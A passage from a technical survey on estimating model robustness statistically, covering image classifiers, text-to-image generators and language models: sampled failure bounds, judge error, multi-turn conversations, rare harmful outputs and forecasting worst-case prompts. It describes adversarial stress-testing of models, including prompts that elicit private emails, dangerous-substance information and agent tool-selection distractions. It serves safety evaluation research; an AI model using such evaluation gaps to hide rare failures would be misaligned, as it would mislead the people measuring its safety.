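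Attack results also suggest that the CIFAR-10 cap is too low. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network that classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, at the benchmark's usual radius of 8 brightness levels. AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so this result doesn't prove that the cap is too low. In the same study, people also failed to recognise many of the attacked images that the network got wrong. Some of the network's remaining failures therefore come from attacks that change what the image shows, which supports the existence of a cap but doesn't determine its value.

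*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows that the cap on robust accuracy is higher if a classifier may fail on a share κ of each input's perturbations. By the paper's formula, if the best possible classifier meets a tolerance of κ = 10% at an input, it is also worst-case robust there within a smaller ball. The smaller ball has 55% of the original radius for two-dimensional inputs but only about 0.05% for CIFAR-10 images, so for those images the tolerance removes nearly all of the worst-case requirement. At a radius of 2 brightness levels, a network trained with CVaR met this tolerance and was correct on 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

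### Which figure to report

Researchers disagree about whether the main measure of robustness should be a worst-case figure or a probability. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models in benign environments. Zhang and Sun add that worst-case robustness often can't be achieved without a serious loss of accuracy, and that aviation certification also allows a small probability of failure.

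The argument for worst-case figures is that an average can hide inputs an attacker could exploit. The ResNet-18 with standard training is an extreme example. It withstands 97.6% of random perturbations, but an attack defeats it on every image. This objection to averages holds even though worst-case robustness is hard to achieve, because that difficulty doesn't make the attack any harder.

When there is no attacker, relying on the worst-case figure can be just as harmful. Someone who chose between the two transformers by their AutoAttack scores would pick the PGD-trained one and get about 11 more mistakes per 100 images under mild noise. The choice of estimate should therefore depend on what can change the inputs.

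| What can happen to the inputs | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|
| Random noise, with the same mix of inputs as in testing | A bound on λ with its confidence level |
| A different mix of known conditions | Failure rates for each condition, or the average p(x) over the most fragile 1/ρ of inputs |
| Conditions that testing never covered | New samples from those conditions |
| A change of up to ε to every input, such as a new camera | A proved lower bound on the robust share q |
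| An attacker who perturbs inputs that arrive at random | The same bound on q; a failed attack is weaker evidence |
| An attacker who also chooses which input to perturb | A certificate for each input as it arrives |

If an attacker can choose the starting input, proving that 98% of inputs are robust offers little protection, because the attacker can start from one of the other 2%. The system then has to check each input's certificate before acting on the label, and it needs a safe response for inputs that have none. A certificate also covers only changes inside the ball around the input, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who puts a large sticker on a road sign.

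## Do local and global estimates work for language models and image generators?

The methods so far mostly assume a classifier, which always returns the same label for the same input. A language model or image generator returns text or an image, often a different one on each run. Sampling still gives valid bounds for these models once we redefine the region, the output and the failure, but most proofs no longer apply.

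Text has no natural norm ball. Changing one letter can change what a prompt asks for, as when "a red ball" becomes "a red bell", while rewriting a whole sentence may preserve its meaning. Testers therefore have to choose which variations of a prompt count as small. They might allow typing errors, or the synonym substitutions that *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues) uses for language models.

| | Image classifier | Language model or image generator |
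|---|---|---|
| Region around an input | Norm ball | Chosen variations of one prompt |
| Output | One label | A random response |
| Failure | The label differs from the reference label | A judge rejects the response |
| Local estimate, p(x) | Over perturbations of x | Over variations of prompt x, its random responses, or both |
| Global estimate, λ | Over the input distribution | Over a distribution of prompts or conversations |

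The judge can be a list of forbidden words, another model or a person. Because responses are random, even an unchanged prompt can have a failure probability between 0 and 1.

### Misspelled prompts for an image generator

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, estimated p(x) for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They misspelled a tenth of the words in a prompt at random and kept only versions whose meaning stayed close to the original. To measure closeness they used CLIP, a model that compares texts and images. They then tested each misspelled version as follows:

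1. Generate images from the original prompt and from the misspelled one, and use CLIP to score how well each image fits the original prompt.
2. Run a statistical test of whether the misspelled prompt's images score lower.
3. Stop if the difference is already clear, or if more images are unlikely to reveal one. Otherwise generate more and test again, for up to five rounds and about 59 images from each prompt.

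For one prompt, 53 of 400 misspelled versions failed. Of the 347 that passed, 246 needed only the first round, so early stopping saved most of the work.

By the paper's definition, a version fails if it changes the distribution of images at all. Nearly every misspelling probably changes it slightly, and a test with more images would detect smaller changes. The estimate of p(x) therefore depends partly on how many images the tester uses.

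ProTIP also stops drawing new misspellings once it has enough evidence. As an earlier section explained, ordinary bounds don't allow this, so Zhang and colleagues use a version of Hoeffding's inequality with a wider margin. After n versions, with a permitted chance of error δ, the margin is

√((0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n).

The prompt passes when the share of harmless versions, minus this margin, reaches a target. In one published example, ProTIP reached a target of 80% after 70 to 100 versions. The inequality doesn't support that. At 100 versions the margin is above 20 percentage points at every confidence level, so even a prompt with no failures would fall short. The published numbers fit if the program used logarithms to base 10, as the derivatives in the paper's appendix do. With natural logarithms, 95% confidence takes at least 146 versions. (A tester who fixed the number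 in advance would need only 14 versions without a failure.)

### When the judge makes mistakes

ProTIP's test is itself a judge with known error rates. Its settings allow it to flag up to 5% of harmless misspellings, and to miss 30% of those that lower the average score by half a standard deviation. In general, if a judge flags a share f of harmless responses and misses a share m of failures, the measured failure rate is

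f·(1 − p) + (1 − m)·p,

where p is the true rate. With f = 5% and m = 30%, a true rate of 0% appears as 5%, and a true rate of 40% appears as 31%. A prompt that no misspelling affects would thus look about 95% robust, so with enough versions ProTIP would reject it at a target of 97%. Sampling more versions makes the measured rate more precise without bringing it closer to the true one.

If we know limits on f and m, we can still bound the true rate:

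(measured rate − f)/(1 − f) ≤ p ≤ measured rate/(1 − m).

If a judge flags no failures in 2,995 responses, the measured failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the judge misses at most 30% of failures, the true rate is below about 0.14%. When the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a measured rate of at least 70% still implies a true rate of at least 68%. But if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the true rate is 0.1%, about nine in ten flagged responses are harmless, and the lower bound on the true rate is close to zero.

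Judge error thus matters much less for common failures than for rare ones. Measuring m is also hard when failures are rare, because the tester needs a collection of real failures to test the judge on. If the judge catches all 100 failures in a random sample of those the model produces, we have 95% confidence that m is below 3%. A judge that has only seen familiar kinds of harm may miss every failure of a new kind.

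### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

Researchers at the University of Illinois and their colleagues have applied binomial bounds to language models in a series of papers. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the design these papers share. The tester specifies a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, has the responses judged, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable response. Lumos itself is a programming language for specifying the distribution. A Lumos program picks random parts of a graph, whose nodes might be facts, objects on a road or questions, and turns them into prompts or images.

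The tests used 1,000 prompts for medical questions and 200 for driving safety, at 95% confidence. In driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave a safe response at most 10% of the time. That bound corresponds to about a dozen safe responses in 200 prompts. Samples of this size can expose frequent failures, but 200 prompts without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

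Chaudhary and colleagues combined a local proof with global sampling to estimate privacy risk. For each of 50 prompts, a verifier called Beaver gave a guarantee that covers every response the model might generate, not just a sample. They then used a concentration bound to account for the choice of prompts. They concluded that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under their adversarial prompts. This method has the same two stages as those in the earlier sections, but the local stage has no sampling error. The remaining sampling error comes from the small number of prompts.

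*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) samples sets of prompts that refer to different demographic groups and bounds the probability that the responses show bias. As in the pairwise definition of global robustness, a failure involves more than one response. Unlike that definition, the bound can be useful even though some biased sets of responses exist, because it concerns their probability.

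Conversations need more care, because each turn depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a model has at least a 99% chance of staying safe in each turn, whatever came before. The guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, over 20 turns and about 61% over 50. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by sorting the states of a conversation into clusters with separate bounds. If 15 of the 20 turns belong to a cluster with 99.9% safety and five to one with 99%, the product rises to about 94%, before allowing for moves between clusters. The certified figure has to use the worst possible sequence of clusters.

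Drawing whole conversations avoids multiplying, because each conversation counts as one independent result. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, do this with random sequences of related questions. For the worst model they tested, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response reached 70%. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tests an AI agent's repeated choices between software tools. It inserts distracting tools over several rounds, each depending on the agent's previous choice, and counts the whole series as one result. For all four models tested and all five kinds of distraction, the upper bound on correct behaviour was below the lower bound without distractions.

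These bounds hold only for the distribution the tester specified. A failure rate of 70% on conversations designed to provoke failures doesn't mean that ordinary users see failures 70% of the time. A low rate on those conversations also wouldn't guarantee a low rate for users who behave differently, as with any other change in the input distribution.

### Responses too rare to sample

A model may answer billions of requests, so a failure too rare to appear in a test sample can still occur in use. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how little sampling reveals about the responses to one fixed prompt. In one example, no sampled response was harmful, so the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was zero. A more random sampling setting produced four harmful responses.

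They therefore compute a lower bound without sampling error. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response. If a search finds two different harmful responses with probabilities of one and two in a million, p(x) is at least three in a million, regardless of how the search found them. Like an adversarial example, this bound can prove that a model fails but can't show that failures are rare. It also relies on the judge being right about each response.

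Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a global version of the problem, estimating the probability that a model would choose a particular rare token given a random input text. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, while each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs.

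They compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Importance sampling draws inputs that favour the rare token and corrects for this with weights, so it has to find actual failures. The main extrapolation method splits each of n sets of activations into two parts and recombines them in all n² ways, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

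Importance sampling gave better estimates, but Wu and Hilton think extrapolation may be necessary when failures are hard to find. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that leads to a particular output is practically impossible, but we can calculate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random.

The ranking also depended on the scoring. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu added multilevel splitting, the method from the section on single inputs. Splitting relies on small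 random steps, which aren't possible in text, so they applied it to the activations.

Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It was best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, while the recombination method was best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Neither method gives a confidence level. Splitting estimates the probability under a curve fitted to the activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a typical error of nearly 50%.

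### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the local failure probabilities of a few hundred prompts to forecast the highest one among many thousands. Here p(x) is the chance that a random response to the fixed prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p(x) for each prompt in a random test sample.
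2. Convert each value to the score −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. The distribution of these values takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. On this scale, that means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a p(x) of at least 0.1% and the worst prompt has 1%. For simplicity, we draw the line through just these two points.

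| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest p(x) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the worst prompt in the test had a p(x) of 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 13% to 29%. Fitting ten points reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

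Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each prompt. This chance can be high even if p(x) is small for every prompt, as with an attacker's repeated random attempts.

They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using several Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

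Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses per prompt and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were much more accurate in that experiment, with an average error of a factor of 1.5. But a keyword search is a crude test for harm, since a refusal may contain the keyword and a harmful response may not.

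The forecast could fail if later prompts come from a different distribution than the test prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that the distributions are the same, but note that real adversaries adapt to the model. The sample may also be too small to show the shape of the tail, and the fitted line, like RoMA's normal curve, can't reveal a rare kind of failure that the sample missed. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues could check had about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions a model may receive. The method has no confidence level, so its errors on past data are the only guide to how far to trust it.

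### Proofs for language models

Chaudhary and colleagues argue in *Lumos* that proof-based verifiers don't scale to modern language models, lose too much precision and need access to parameters that companies keep secret. Randomised smoothing doesn't need that access, but *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a smoothed language model takes orders of magnitude more computation to run than the original.

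*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing to certify that a system still detects a harmful prompt after limited changes to the text. Certifying 50 prompts, with a million samples for each, took about two weeks on eight powerful graphics processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence, so the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all 50 are true. The certificates apply only to changes to those 50 prompts.

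A narrower property can hold for every prompt. For systems with one task, such as a customer support bot, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit the probability of responses outside that task, even when an adversary writes the prompt. This limit is closer to a global proof than anything sampling can give. It doesn't guarantee that responses within the task are correct or harmless, and a general-purpose assistant has no narrow task to certify.
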